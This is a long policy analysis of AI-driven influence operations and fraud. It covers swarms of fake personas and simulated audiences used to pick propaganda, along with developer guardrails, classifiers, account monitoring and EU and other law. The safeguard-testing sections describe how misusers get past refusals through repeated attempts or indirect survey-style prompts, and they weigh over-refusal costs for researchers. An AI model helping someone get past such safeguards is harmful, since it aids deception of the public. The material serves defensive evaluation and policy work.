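*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) warns about much larger numbers of invented people working together. Each AI agent in such a "swarm" would keep up a persona, join real communities and adjust to the reactions it gets. Older networks of fake accounts could often be detected because they posted the same text, but a language model can word every post differently. *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026), a summary from the University of British Columbia, describes the main danger as "synthetic consensus", the illusion that everyone agrees.

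The *Science* article is a warning about swarms that people could build, not a measurement of one in operation, and the parts it describes might work less well together than separately. Running many personas could also make a swarm easier to detect. Simulated people tend to be too alike, even when each is believable alone, and Tchernichovski and Jacoby suggest using this sameness to detect AI in a population. This would work best against many accounts discussing one subject. It would barely help find 31 fakes among 1,531 respondents, because so few can't noticeably reduce the overall variety.

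Documents about GoLaxy, a Chinese company, come closest to showing how such a swarm could be built. Researchers at Vanderbilt University obtained nearly 400 pages of them, which Vanderbilt (2025) has been releasing in stages. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) summarises an article by two of the researchers, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson. They say GoLaxy's systems continually collect material from social media, build psychological profiles of individuals and tailor AI personas' content to each person's values, beliefs and vulnerabilities.

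If the documents are genuine, they show what GoLaxy wanted to do or wanted others to believe it could do, but not that the profiles were accurate or that the personas changed anyone's mind. Companies that sell influence have an incentive to exaggerate, as Simulmatics did when it claimed credit for Kennedy's victory. Even with accurate profiles, tailoring seems to add little to persuasion. The plan's use of many convincing fake people probably deserves more attention, since it could work without any tailoring.

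### What known operations have done

The best evidence of actual misuse comes from AI companies, because they can read their users' requests. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* that it had banned accounts behind two influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian.

The Russian operators targeted Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They appeared to control a Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in the region. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that a fabricated identity was behind the center, but that its local employees were real and apparently did not know who they were working for. These employees wrote much of what the center published. The operators also used ChatGPT to fake leaked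 documents, although NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) says they mostly used it to write reports to their superiors.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists and got nearly 100 articles published under their names. They also used ChatGPT to write social media comments in bulk.

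Demographic fidelity contributed little to either operation. Someone posing as a journalist needs a professional manner and a plausible biography, but doesn't have to answer questions as a typical 50-year-old would. Where the Russians needed local knowledge, they hired local people, who know more about their own countries than a model does and have real names and faces. The mass comments came closest to faking public opinion, and Antoniuk reports that they drew little attention.

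The stories that the operators planted in the press did better. OpenAI found that campaigns built on established media outlets seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. Some of the Russian claims spread far enough to draw official denials, and the operators reported that one story had prompted a response from a member of the European Parliament. Another Russian campaign, which OpenAI described in August 2026, seemed to have reached relatively few people, even though it had built a website with copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia.

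### Production, reach and effect

The number of articles an operation publishes measures its output, and the number of people who read them measures its reach. Its effect can be measured only by a change in what those people think or do. OpenAI's evidence covers output well and reach partly, but includes no measurement of opinion. The operators' own reports are a poor guide to their success, because people tend to make their work sound good when reporting to superiors.

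DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, makes this distinction for influence operations in general. She accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but says it is still unclear whether the campaigns influence public opinion. Her examples include Iranian state propagandists who used Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns and to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral, and a former editor-in-chief of the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova who used it to mass-produce articles. These uses save staff time, whether or not the resulting propaganda works any better. The field experiment in which eight weeks of covert argument barely changed opinions is another reason not to assume it does.

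An operation can also do harm without changing anyone's opinion of the issue. A politician who sees hundreds of invented constituents oppose a law may vote against it. A newspaper may report a false lead in a poll. Researchers who looked only for shifts in public opinion would miss both harms.

No known influence operation has tested its messages on a simulated audience. GoLaxy's documents come closest, but they describe profiling real people to tailor content to them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's investigators could notice such tests on their own services, so the lack of reported cases is some evidence that operators seldom run them there. An operation that used its own copy of an open-weight model would leave no record with either company, and would probably become known only through a leak or a defector.

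## Choosing and testing safeguards at the model developer

Anyone who simulates an audience with a commercial model has to send each message to the company that operates the model, which can refuse the request, keep a record of it or close the account. Developers have used these powers mainly to stop models from writing harmful text. This leaves a gap when someone already has the text and only wants to know which version would do the most damage. GPT-4 would not write anti-vaccination posts, but it did predict which existing ones would discourage the most people from getting vaccinated.

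### Restricting predictions as well as text

Hewitt and colleagues, who ran that test, proposed a second-order guardrail in their 2024 preprint. It would stop a model from simulating how people would react to harmful material, rather than from writing the material. They wanted exceptions for approved research and content moderation. They notified OpenAI and Anthropic three months before releasing their results.

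The exceptions are necessary because honest and dishonest users may make the same request. A moderator with 90 posts and time to check only ten might ask a model which are most harmful, and a propagandist might ask the same question to choose which ten to publish. A request to write a fake bank letter is good evidence of the user's intent, but a request to rank posts is much weaker evidence. A guardrail without exceptions would also have blocked the experiment that revealed the problem.

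No developer seems to have publicly adopted the proposal. The current safety frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not specifically restrict simulating reactions to harmful material. A company could have trained its models to refuse such requests without announcing it, so an assessor should test the model as well as read the policy.

### What developers have committed to

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out its rules for handling the most dangerous capabilities. In the first version, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risks and graded each from low to critical. It rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk as medium in 2024, then removed persuasion from the list in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable.

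OpenAI did not explain in that announcement which of these criteria persuasion fails. The last is the most likely, since opinions change slowly and tend to drift back. That criterion is a weaker reason to leave out fraud, because someone who has sent their savings to a stranger may never recover them.

OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (a description of how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, such as those that led to the Russian and Iranian bans in October 2026. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. OpenAI also promised to publish its findings on tracked risks with each frontier model and to report on how it checks the related safeguards, but neither promise now covers persuasion.

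OpenAI addressed manipulation again in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules. The framework lists "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks. Manipulation is the only one of the four without tiers of increasing danger, and OpenAI calls its approach to it "exploratory". OpenAI thinks monitoring a model after release will often work better than testing it beforehand.

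That is reasonable for influence operations, whose harm depends on how many accounts people run and what they do with them. But monitoring detects only what someone has decided to look for, and operators who test their messages on simulated readers may never ask the model to write anything objectionable.

The framework is poorly suited to ordinary fraud. OpenAI's examples of severe harm are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. All the romance and false-friendship fraud that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025 caused $929 million in losses, spread over thousands of victims.

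OpenAI is now revising the older framework again. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) cites early evidence that its model Astra might have critical hacking abilities, as well as a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, also attributes the rewrite to cyber risk, so there is no particular reason to expect persuasion to return to the list.

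Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction. In September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2025), and it kept the threshold in the April 2026 version (Google DeepMind, 2026). A model reaches the threshold if someone could use it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and severe harm could reasonably result. The company would then have to make a documented case that its safeguards were sufficient before releasing the model. The 2026 framework describes this threshold as exploratory too.

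Google's threshold concerns changes in belief "over the course of interactions with the model". When a model simulates an audience to select a post, the people who then read the post never interact with the model. A model could therefore be excellent at choosing propaganda and remain below the threshold.

The same is true of Google's tests. A company representative told Axios that Google had developed evaluations with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) describes a method in which researchers measure participants' attitudes, then randomly assign them to a model explicitly instructed to manipulate, a model without that instruction, or a comparison group without AI. The researchers then measure attitudes again, observe what participants do and debrief them. They examine both how well manipulation works and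 how readily the model attempts it. To cover simulated audiences, they could add one group that reads messages the model has selected and another that reads messages chosen at random from the same set.

Anthropic left persuasion out of the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to these frameworks, because it thought the capability was not yet understood well enough. It relies more on its usage policy. The August 2025 revision of that policy allowed more ordinary political writing but kept the bans on deceptive political uses and on targeting voters. The targeting ban comes closer to a second-order guardrail than a ban on harmful text does, because it applies to how someone plans a campaign as well as to what they write. It would not obviously apply to a fraudster choosing between fake bank letters, though Anthropic bans fraud separately.

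### Rules, refusals and data

Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel (2025), in *Protecting society from AI misuse*, argue that developers will sometimes be justified in restricting capabilities. Developers could limit who has access to a model or what people use it for, filter its output, or make the output traceable.

The easiest measure is a usage policy that explicitly prohibits simulating reactions to material intended to deceive or harm. Developers can't detect violations with a policy alone, but honest users will know what is prohibited, and the developer will have clear grounds for closing an account that breaks the rules.

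Developers can also train the model to refuse. Costello and colleagues found that several leading models would argue for a conspiracy theory when the researchers' instructions allowed them to lie, but GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused. This shows that a highly capable model can refuse manipulative work, but the researchers had openly asked it to promote a falsehood. A request to answer a survey as a 70-year-old who has just read a post may not reveal the user's purpose, and a model that refused every such request would be useless for research on misinformation.

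Limiting the release of detailed data about people is another safeguard. The models in the study of young smokers, for example, improved once they had each person's earlier ratings. A research team could publish its method and summary results, and give individual records only to people who agree not to use them for targeting. If the team published those records instead, they would be permanently available to everyone.

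Restricting data would do much less to stop people from simulating groups. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes models that predicted which social media posts Serbian participants would react to, without any training on such data. They scored 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers warn that someone could run thousands of these agents and benefit from their combined output, even though each agent is unreliable. This concern has some merit, but extra agents built on the same model would mostly repeat its errors.

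### When almost every request is innocent

Developers can screen every request before the model answers, using a classifier, a separate program that estimates how likely a request is to be harmful. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) combines safeguards that block requests with monitoring of how people use its models. The difficulty for a second-order guardrail is that harmful simulations are probably very rare.

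Suppose a model receives a million simulation requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier catches 95 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Legitimate requests | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All requests | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

The chance that a flagged request is harmful is

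$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%.$$

This is the base-rate problem. Although the classifier is right about 99 per cent of all requests, more than 99 per cent of those it flags are legitimate, because legitimate requests far outnumber harmful ones. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each flagged request, reviewing them all would take about 840 hours, or nearly nine hours for every harmful request found.

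Catching the last 5 harmful requests would barely change the share of alarms that are correct. To make half of them correct, the developer would have to reduce the false alarm rate from 1 in 100 harmless requests to about 1 in 10,500. The share also depends heavily on how common misuse is, which nobody knows. If 10,000 of the million requests were harmful, the same classifier would produce 9,500 correct alarms and 9,900 false ones.

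Whether 9,999 false alarms are acceptable depends on how the developer responds to each alarm. If the model asks for more information about the project, a researcher loses a few minutes. Refusing the request does more damage. Closing the account because of one alarm would be indefensible, since more than 99 in 100 alarms would be false.

### What account history adds

Someone choosing between 90 messages will probably make many requests, so a developer can look for accounts that set off the classifier repeatedly. Suppose 5 accounts send 20 harmful requests each, for a total of 100, and 19,998 accounts send 50 legitimate requests each. The developer investigates any account that sets off the classifier at least 5 times.

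All 5 harmful accounts would almost certainly qualify. Legitimate accounts would average 0.5 false alarms each, and if these fell at random, only about 3 of the 19,998 accounts would reach 5 false alarms. The developer would then investigate about 8 accounts, 5 of them harmful. Using account history would raise the share of correct alarms from under 1 per cent to over 60 per cent with the same classifier.

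False alarms fall repeatedly on the same accounts, such as those of people who study vaccine rumours. If 100 of the accounts belong to such researchers, and the classifier wrongly flags 20 per cent of their requests, about 98 of those accounts will reach 5 alarms. The developer now has roughly 105 accounts to investigate, of which still only 5 are harmful and most belong to researchers working on the problem the safeguard is meant to solve.

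Investigators would need to consider more than the number of alarms an account triggers. A university address, a published study plan and requests for both accurate and false messages suggest research, though none proves it. An account that also asks for help creating false identities deserves more suspicion. If misusers spread their requests over several accounts, the developer has to connect those accounts through payment details or similar patterns of use. That means examining more information about innocent customers too, so the developer should limit how long it keeps the records and who can read them.

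### Vetted access

With vetted access, the developer checks who researchers are and what they plan to do before lifting the restriction for their project. If all 100 researchers in the example registered, the developer could monitor them separately and would have about 8 other accounts to investigate, 5 of them harmful. Google DeepMind lists user verification among its possible safeguards, along with monitoring and action against accounts.

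To decide who qualifies, a developer could ask every applicant for a named person in charge, a description of the material, and an account of how the results will be used. Requiring approval from a university ethics committee would be simple, but it would exclude journalists, charities and moderators at small platforms, who have no such committee. The experiment that secretly ran AI accounts on Reddit would also have met that requirement, since the University of Zurich had approved it. The university gave the lead researcher a warning only afterwards. Permission should expire when the project does, because a legitimate account is valuable to anyone who can steal or borrow it.

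Vetting users is more appropriate for detailed simulations of harmful material than for ordinary questions. For example, a student who wants to know how farmers might react to a proposed tax should not have to prove their identity.

### Testing the safeguard

Tests must also measure false alarms, because a safeguard that blocks everything will catch every harmful request. Testers should pair each harmful request with a legitimate one that is as similar as possible. For example, a tester might ask the model which anti-vaccination post would discourage the most older people from getting vaccinated, and then which public health leaflet would encourage the most. If the safeguard blocks both, it is probably reacting to the subject. Other pairs should cover fraud and elections, several population groups and languages, and both blunt and indirect wording. Testers should also send some identical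 requests from a vetted moderator's account and an unknown one, to check that the exception for vetted moderators works.

Counting refusals isn't enough to test a safeguard, because a model may refuse to rank a set of posts and then reveal the ranking by answering survey questions as somebody who has read each one. Testers can measure this with posts from archived experiments, whose effects on real people are already known, so they don't have to show harmful messages to new participants. They collect whatever the model reveals about the posts and calculate how closely it correlates with the known effects. Without a guardrail, the correlation for the anti-vaccination posts was 0.49. An effective guardrail should bring it close to zero, even if the testers rephrase their requests.

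Testers should try to get past a safeguard repeatedly, as a misuser would. If it blocks 95 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so the developer can measure the actual chance only by giving skilled testers time to try. Each blocked attempt also adds an alarm to the account's history, which is a good reason to test the classifier and the account monitoring together.

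Bickley points out that companies can change or retire their models without notice. A safeguard that worked in March may therefore have stopped working by September. To have an 80 per cent chance of noticing that the share of harmful requests blocked has fallen from 95 to 90 per cent, testers need about

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.90)}{0.05^2} \approx 430$$

harmful requests for each version of the model. Repeating the same requests makes comparison easier, but testers should keep some of them secret and add new ones, in case the developer has trained the model to recognise the old ones.

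Measuring rare false alarms takes far more requests. By the same $3/n$ rule of thumb used for rare harms, a developer would need 30,000 legitimate requests without an alarm to be reasonably sure that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000. Only real traffic is likely to supply that many, and reviewers would have to read a sample of it to confirm that the requests were legitimate.

Outsiders should run at least some of these tests. Google DeepMind's process includes automated evaluations and red teaming, in which people try to defeat the safeguards, but the company itself decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* supports the latest changes but criticises the company's reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

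### Models that anyone can download

None of this stops somebody who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. The developer has no account to close and no records to inspect, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that releasing a model's parameters may allow people to remove any safeguards trained into it. *The Safety Divide*, a report by the ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, describes how researchers easily steered several popular open-source models into producing antisemitic and dangerous content. Open-weight models also did well at forecasting the results of the experiments in the *Nature* study, so people could misuse them for prediction as well as for writing.

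Determined and competent misusers can avoid a second-order guardrail entirely, as the objection says, but many misusers take the convenient option. The scam workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT every day, and so did the Russian and Iranian operators whom OpenAI caught, even though using it exposed them to discovery.

The formula for the gain from choosing messages, $G = r \times \sigma \times i$, can be used to estimate roughly how much a guardrail reduces that gain. Suppose that the true effects of 90 messages have a spread ($\sigma$) of 1 percentage point and that someone publishes the 5 predicted to work best, so that $i$ is about 2. A commercial model whose predictions have a correlation ($r$) of 0.6 with the true effects yields a gain of 1.2 points over random choice. An open-weight model with a correlation of 0.5 yields 1.0, and the person's own hunches, at 0.2,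 yield 0.4. Blocking the commercial model therefore reduces the gain by 0.2 points for someone who switches to the open-weight model and by 0.8 for someone who relies on hunches instead. The guardrail's value depends mostly on how many people would switch, which no study has measured.

Google DeepMind allows for this by considering what other models can already do. If an equally capable public model has few safeguards, the company may judge that releasing its own adds little risk. That reasoning is fair for a single release, but if every developer follows it, each can cite the others' models and none has to add safeguards. Google says that some safeguards greatly benefit society only if the whole industry adopts them.

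A developer that publishes an open-weight model has to do most of this work before release. It should test the model after removing its safeguards, because some users will remove them. It could also withhold a version trained specifically on people's survey answers, or give that version only to vetted researchers. These restrictions would not help much if the training data are already public, as they are for SocSci210, because anyone with enough computing power can repeat the training.

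### The cost to honest research

Simulation could let health departments test more leaflets before paying for a trial and help platforms learn which rumours to correct first. Researchers are counting on it to improve. Jacy Anthis, who studies language models as stand-ins for human participants, told Stanford HAI that another year of work could substantially improve it if more researchers joined in.

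Even if the false alarm rate is only 1 per cent, the false alarms would mainly affect people who study vaccines, extremism or fraud. Refusals could also distort their results. Suppose a researcher simulates 1,000 people's reactions to a conspiracy theory, and the model refuses to answer for 100 of the 200 who would believe it. Only 11 per cent of the remaining 900 answers would express belief, instead of 20 per cent, so the researcher would underestimate the danger of the theory by almost half.

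A developer can reduce this damage by offering a quick appeal against refusals and by keeping older versions of a model available to vetted researchers, which would also let others repeat their work. It should also tell users when it has blocked a request. Giving a worse answer without saying so might waste some of a malicious user's time, but it could also lead a health researcher to print the wrong leaflet.

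## Choosing safeguards in law, platforms, payments and surveys

A model developer can't supervise someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. But a fraudster still needs a bank to move the victim's money, a propagandist needs somewhere to publish, and a fake survey respondent needs an invitation. Banks, platforms and survey firms can therefore intervene without knowing which model anyone used.

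| Protection | Harm it addresses | Who must act | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation and exploitation | Companies that prey on customers | Regulators | Cases are hard to prove | Very little enforcement so far |
| Limits on political profiling | Tailored political advertisements | Platforms, campaigns | Honest campaigns lose reach | Tailoring adds little, so the benefit is probably small |
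| AI labels | Machines posing as people | Developers, publishers | Only the honest comply | Labels did not reduce persuasion |
| Proof of personhood | Large numbers of fake accounts | Identity issuers, platforms | Privacy, exclusion | Mostly theoretical |
| Payment delays and refunds | Fraud losses | Banks | Honest payments held up | Refunds help victims, but their effect on the amount of fraud is unclear |
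| Verified recruitment | Fake survey respondents | Polling firms | Expensive samples | Fewer absurd answers |

### What the European Union bans

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law covering all 27 member states, comes closest to banning the misuse of demographically faithful models. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists nine prohibited practices, of which the first two are harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a regulator has to establish four things to show that somebody broke the ban on manipulation:

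1. Somebody sold, supplied or used an AI system.
2. The system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques were meant to distort people's behaviour materially, or had that effect. They must have appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, leading to one they would not otherwise have made.
4. This caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to.

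The Commission's guidelines also require a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behaviour and the harm. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* gives one of their examples, a chatbot that imitates a friend's voice to scam someone. The guidelines are not binding. *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

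For the second ban, the regulator must show that the system exploited a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, rather than that it used a manipulative technique. The guidelines' examples include deceptive offers aimed at older people and an algorithm that targets people in low-income postcodes with predatory financial products. The list of vulnerabilities is closed, so a fraud aimed at recently bereaved people would have to come under the first ban unless the victims were also old, disabled or poor.

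Neither ban requires an intention to harm, which helps with cases like the lender that invents deadlines for customers who panic. Suppose 20 per cent of its poorer customers take an expensive loan without a deadline, and 26 per cent do with a false one. If the deadline deterred nobody, it accounts for $(26-20)/26$, or 23 per cent, of the loans in the second group. The lender's own tests would be good evidence that it had distorted the group's behaviour, but no borrower could show that her loan was among that 23 per cent. A regulator may not need her to, because both bans protect groups as well as individuals. If the lender had tested the deadline only on a simulated audience, the records could still help to prove what it was trying to do.

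The bans are poorly suited to political persuasion. The guidelines divide harm into financial, physical and psychological types, and a changed vote is not obviously any of these. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that profiling for political targeting could significantly affect citizens without causing significant harm in the legal sense. Ordinary advertising that obeys the law also falls outside the bans under Recital 29, part of the Act's preamble. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* adds that the distortion has to go beyond "lawful persuasion".

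### What is in force, and what regulators have done

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act with a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that the regulation postponed some duties and added new bans. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new dates for "high-risk" systems. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the EU did not postpone the duties to disclose chatbots and deepfakes.

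| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation and exploitation | In force since February 2025 |
| Commission's powers over general-purpose models | In force since August 2026 |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | In force since August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output | In force since August 2026 for new systems and 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| Duties for high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |

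The postponed duties would cover AI systems meant to influence how people vote. But the Act exempts tools whose output voters don't see directly, such as software for organising a campaign. A party that used a simulated audience to choose a slogan, then printed the slogan itself, could argue that the simulation was exempt.

National authorities enforce the bans and can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. About a year after the bans took effect, another post in the Future of Privacy Forum's series reported that nobody had announced any enforcement. In September 2026, the Danish agency Digitaliseringsstyrelsen announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* that it had completed its first inspections for banned practices, apparently including some in telemarketing. The agency's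 remit includes both manipulation and exploitation, according to its guide to the bans.

The best-known investigation under the EU's AI Act concerns hacking rather than manipulation. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) describes reports that the EU's AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents hacked other companies, and notes that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers this. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) calls the investigation the first test of the rules, which suggests that no major manipulation case came before it.

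### The European code for general-purpose models

The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess "systemic" risks. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which the European Commission describes as voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the code names four risks that developers must always assess, including harmful manipulation.

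The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) includes a definition of that risk, which covers distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers "through persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting". This is broader than Google DeepMind's threshold because the target does not have to talk to the model, so it could include using a simulated audience to choose propaganda. Developers still need realistic tests. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of companies that had signed the code was still discussing at the meeting which scenarios to use.

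The obligations cover few companies. In a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the drafters of the safety chapter say they assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the number is 6 times the model's parameters times its training tokens. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

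$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) \approx 7 \times 10^{23},$$

about a fourteenth of the threshold. Yet in the *Science* study of political persuasion, a reward model made a Llama model of roughly this size slightly more persuasive than GPT-4o. The Commission can designate smaller models as risky, but it would have to notice them first.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the European market, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). McNeil's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the AI Office was hiring 38 more people and had opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. This channel could be more useful here than further model tests, because employees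 may be the only people who know that a company has been simulating its customers' weaknesses.

### Political advertising

A separate EU regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, directly restricts tailoring. Advertisers and platforms may use personal data to target political advertisements online only if they collected the data from the person concerned and that person explicitly agreed to this use. Even with consent, they may not use sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion or political opinions to profile people. Each advertisement must also be labelled with who paid for it.

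Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU, and Meta called the requirements unworkable. The ban on profiling alone would probably have made little difference, because tailoring adds so little to persuasion. Ending the advertisements has a larger effect because it reduces the number of people a campaign can reach, but it restricts honest campaigns too. New parties that can't afford posters or a large staff probably lose the most.

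The regulation also leaves out most of the methods used in known influence operations. It doesn't cover ordinary users who give their own opinions without payment, and people running fake accounts will pose as such users. A party can still test 90 slogans on a simulated audience built from published survey results and send the most effective one to everybody, because this doesn't involve profiling the recipients.

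### American, British and Chinese rules

American prosecutors can use the wire fraud statute, which covers deception for money by electronic communication, whether a person or a model wrote the message. Since 2024, a Federal Trade Commission rule has also prohibited posing as a business or government agency. A 2019 California law forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity to sell them something or influence their vote. None of these laws regulates simulating how victims would react, though a record of the simulation could help prove intent.

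Britain's Fraud Act 2006 goes a little further by making it a crime to make or supply an "article", which can be a computer program or data, knowing that it is designed for use in fraud or intending it to be used that way. Someone who sold simulated pensioners to scammers for testing fake bank letters could be breaking this law even if no victim had paid yet. China concentrates on disclosure. Since September 2025, it has required visible labels on much AI-generated content and hidden marks in the files.

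All these laws have limited force against a scam compound in another country. They work better against businesses with an address, staff and money to lose, which is a reason to place duties on the companies that fraudsters and propagandists depend on.

### Digital twins built without a person's knowledge

An insurer could build a digital twin of a customer from purchased data and use it to test which letter would make him drop a claim. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) calls a model of how someone thinks a "shadow twin" when it is made without that person's knowledge or meaningful consent. It may use the person's own records or those of similar people instead.

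Bonagiri and colleagues argue that rules should assume "dual use" from the start, instead of treating misuse as an exception. In their main example, a clinic simulates a depressed patient to predict whether a blunt message would motivate him or make him ashamed. A company could use the same prediction to choose the message that exploits him most effectively. Safeguards in the clinic's product would not stop outsiders from building their own simulation of him, because employers, platforms and data brokers already hold much of the necessary data.

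One proposal for digital twins of people would require separate consent for collecting data, modelling a person's mind, running simulations, acting on the results and sharing them. Organisations would have to keep a record of each simulation and let people challenge any resulting claims about themselves. Independent reviewers would examine risky uses, including political persuasion. These duties would apply to any twin with the power to influence somebody, even an inaccurate one.

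This argument includes no measurements of how often anyone builds shadow twins or how well they work. Existing twins capture little about individuals, so an insurer that relied on one would often be wrong about its customers. These errors would harm customers in a different way from skilful manipulation, and being able to see and dispute the predictions would help them. The proposal can restrain clinics, insurers and employers, but not criminals, who won't ask for consent.

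Consent is also a poor defence against inferences about groups. Suppose 1,000 members of a religious minority agree to answer a survey, and a company uses the answers to simulate the whole minority. If one respondent withdraws, the estimated share of the minority holding any given view changes by at most 0.1 percentage points. Members who never took part can't withdraw, although the simulation describes them too. European data protection law gives rights to identifiable people, so it generally doesn't cover statistical summaries of groups.

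The law does apply once the company uses the group's traits to make a prediction about a particular customer, because the company is then processing information about her. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that organisations may avoid the law by claiming to model only "a class of people" while still using the result on individuals. If the company never singles anyone out, only a rule about how the model is used can protect the group. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities is such a rule, since it applies regardless of whose data the company used, but it does not list religion or ethnicity.

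### Do AI labels reduce persuasion?

Lawmakers like labels because they are inexpensive and leave people free to read what they want. Even generative systems that were on the European market before August 2026 must now mark their output in a machine-readable form (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). But readers see no label unless a platform detects the mark and displays one.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested visible labels on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Each participant read an AI-written message about a policy, which was labelled as written by an AI, labelled as written by a human expert, or left unlabelled. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. This fits the experiments in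 three countries in which voters knew that an AI was trying to persuade them, and Tomaino's finding that an AI can persuade people more when they know it is an AI.

A label probably matters more when the speaker's identity is part of the argument, as it was for the invented people on Reddit, but none of these experiments tested that. Someone running a false account also has a strong incentive to remove the label.

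Partial labelling could help deceivers by making unlabelled comments seem more trustworthy. Imagine a forum with 1,000 comments, half of them written by AI, where 400 of the AI comments are labelled. The 600 unlabelled comments include 100 written by AI, posted by people who wanted to hide that fact. Before the labelling, a sensible reader would have given any comment a 50 per cent chance of being written by AI. Afterwards, the reader would give an unlabelled comment only about a 17 per cent chance.

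### Proof of personhood

A personhood credential is a digital token showing that its holder is a real person without showing which one. A government office or company checks each applicant once, to prevent anyone from getting two credentials. The holder's phone can then use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to prove to a website that the holder has a valid credential, without revealing anything else. The phone also generates a different permanent code for each website, so a site can detect a second account from the same holder, but sites cannot link the holder's accounts by comparing codes.

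Requiring a credential to show that a person opened each account would make mass deception more expensive. If people rented out their credentials for $20 each, the 2,000 or so panel accounts needed to get 31 fakes into a poll would cost about $40,000, far more than the answers themselves. But the credential wouldn't show that the same person writes the posts, so the real employees of the Russian front organisation in Latin America would have passed easily.

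Privacy depends on the issuer as well as the cryptography. An issuer that scans irises or passports holds information that a thief or government could want, and a badly designed system might let it see where people use their credentials. A person whose application fails might also lose access to every site that requires a credential.

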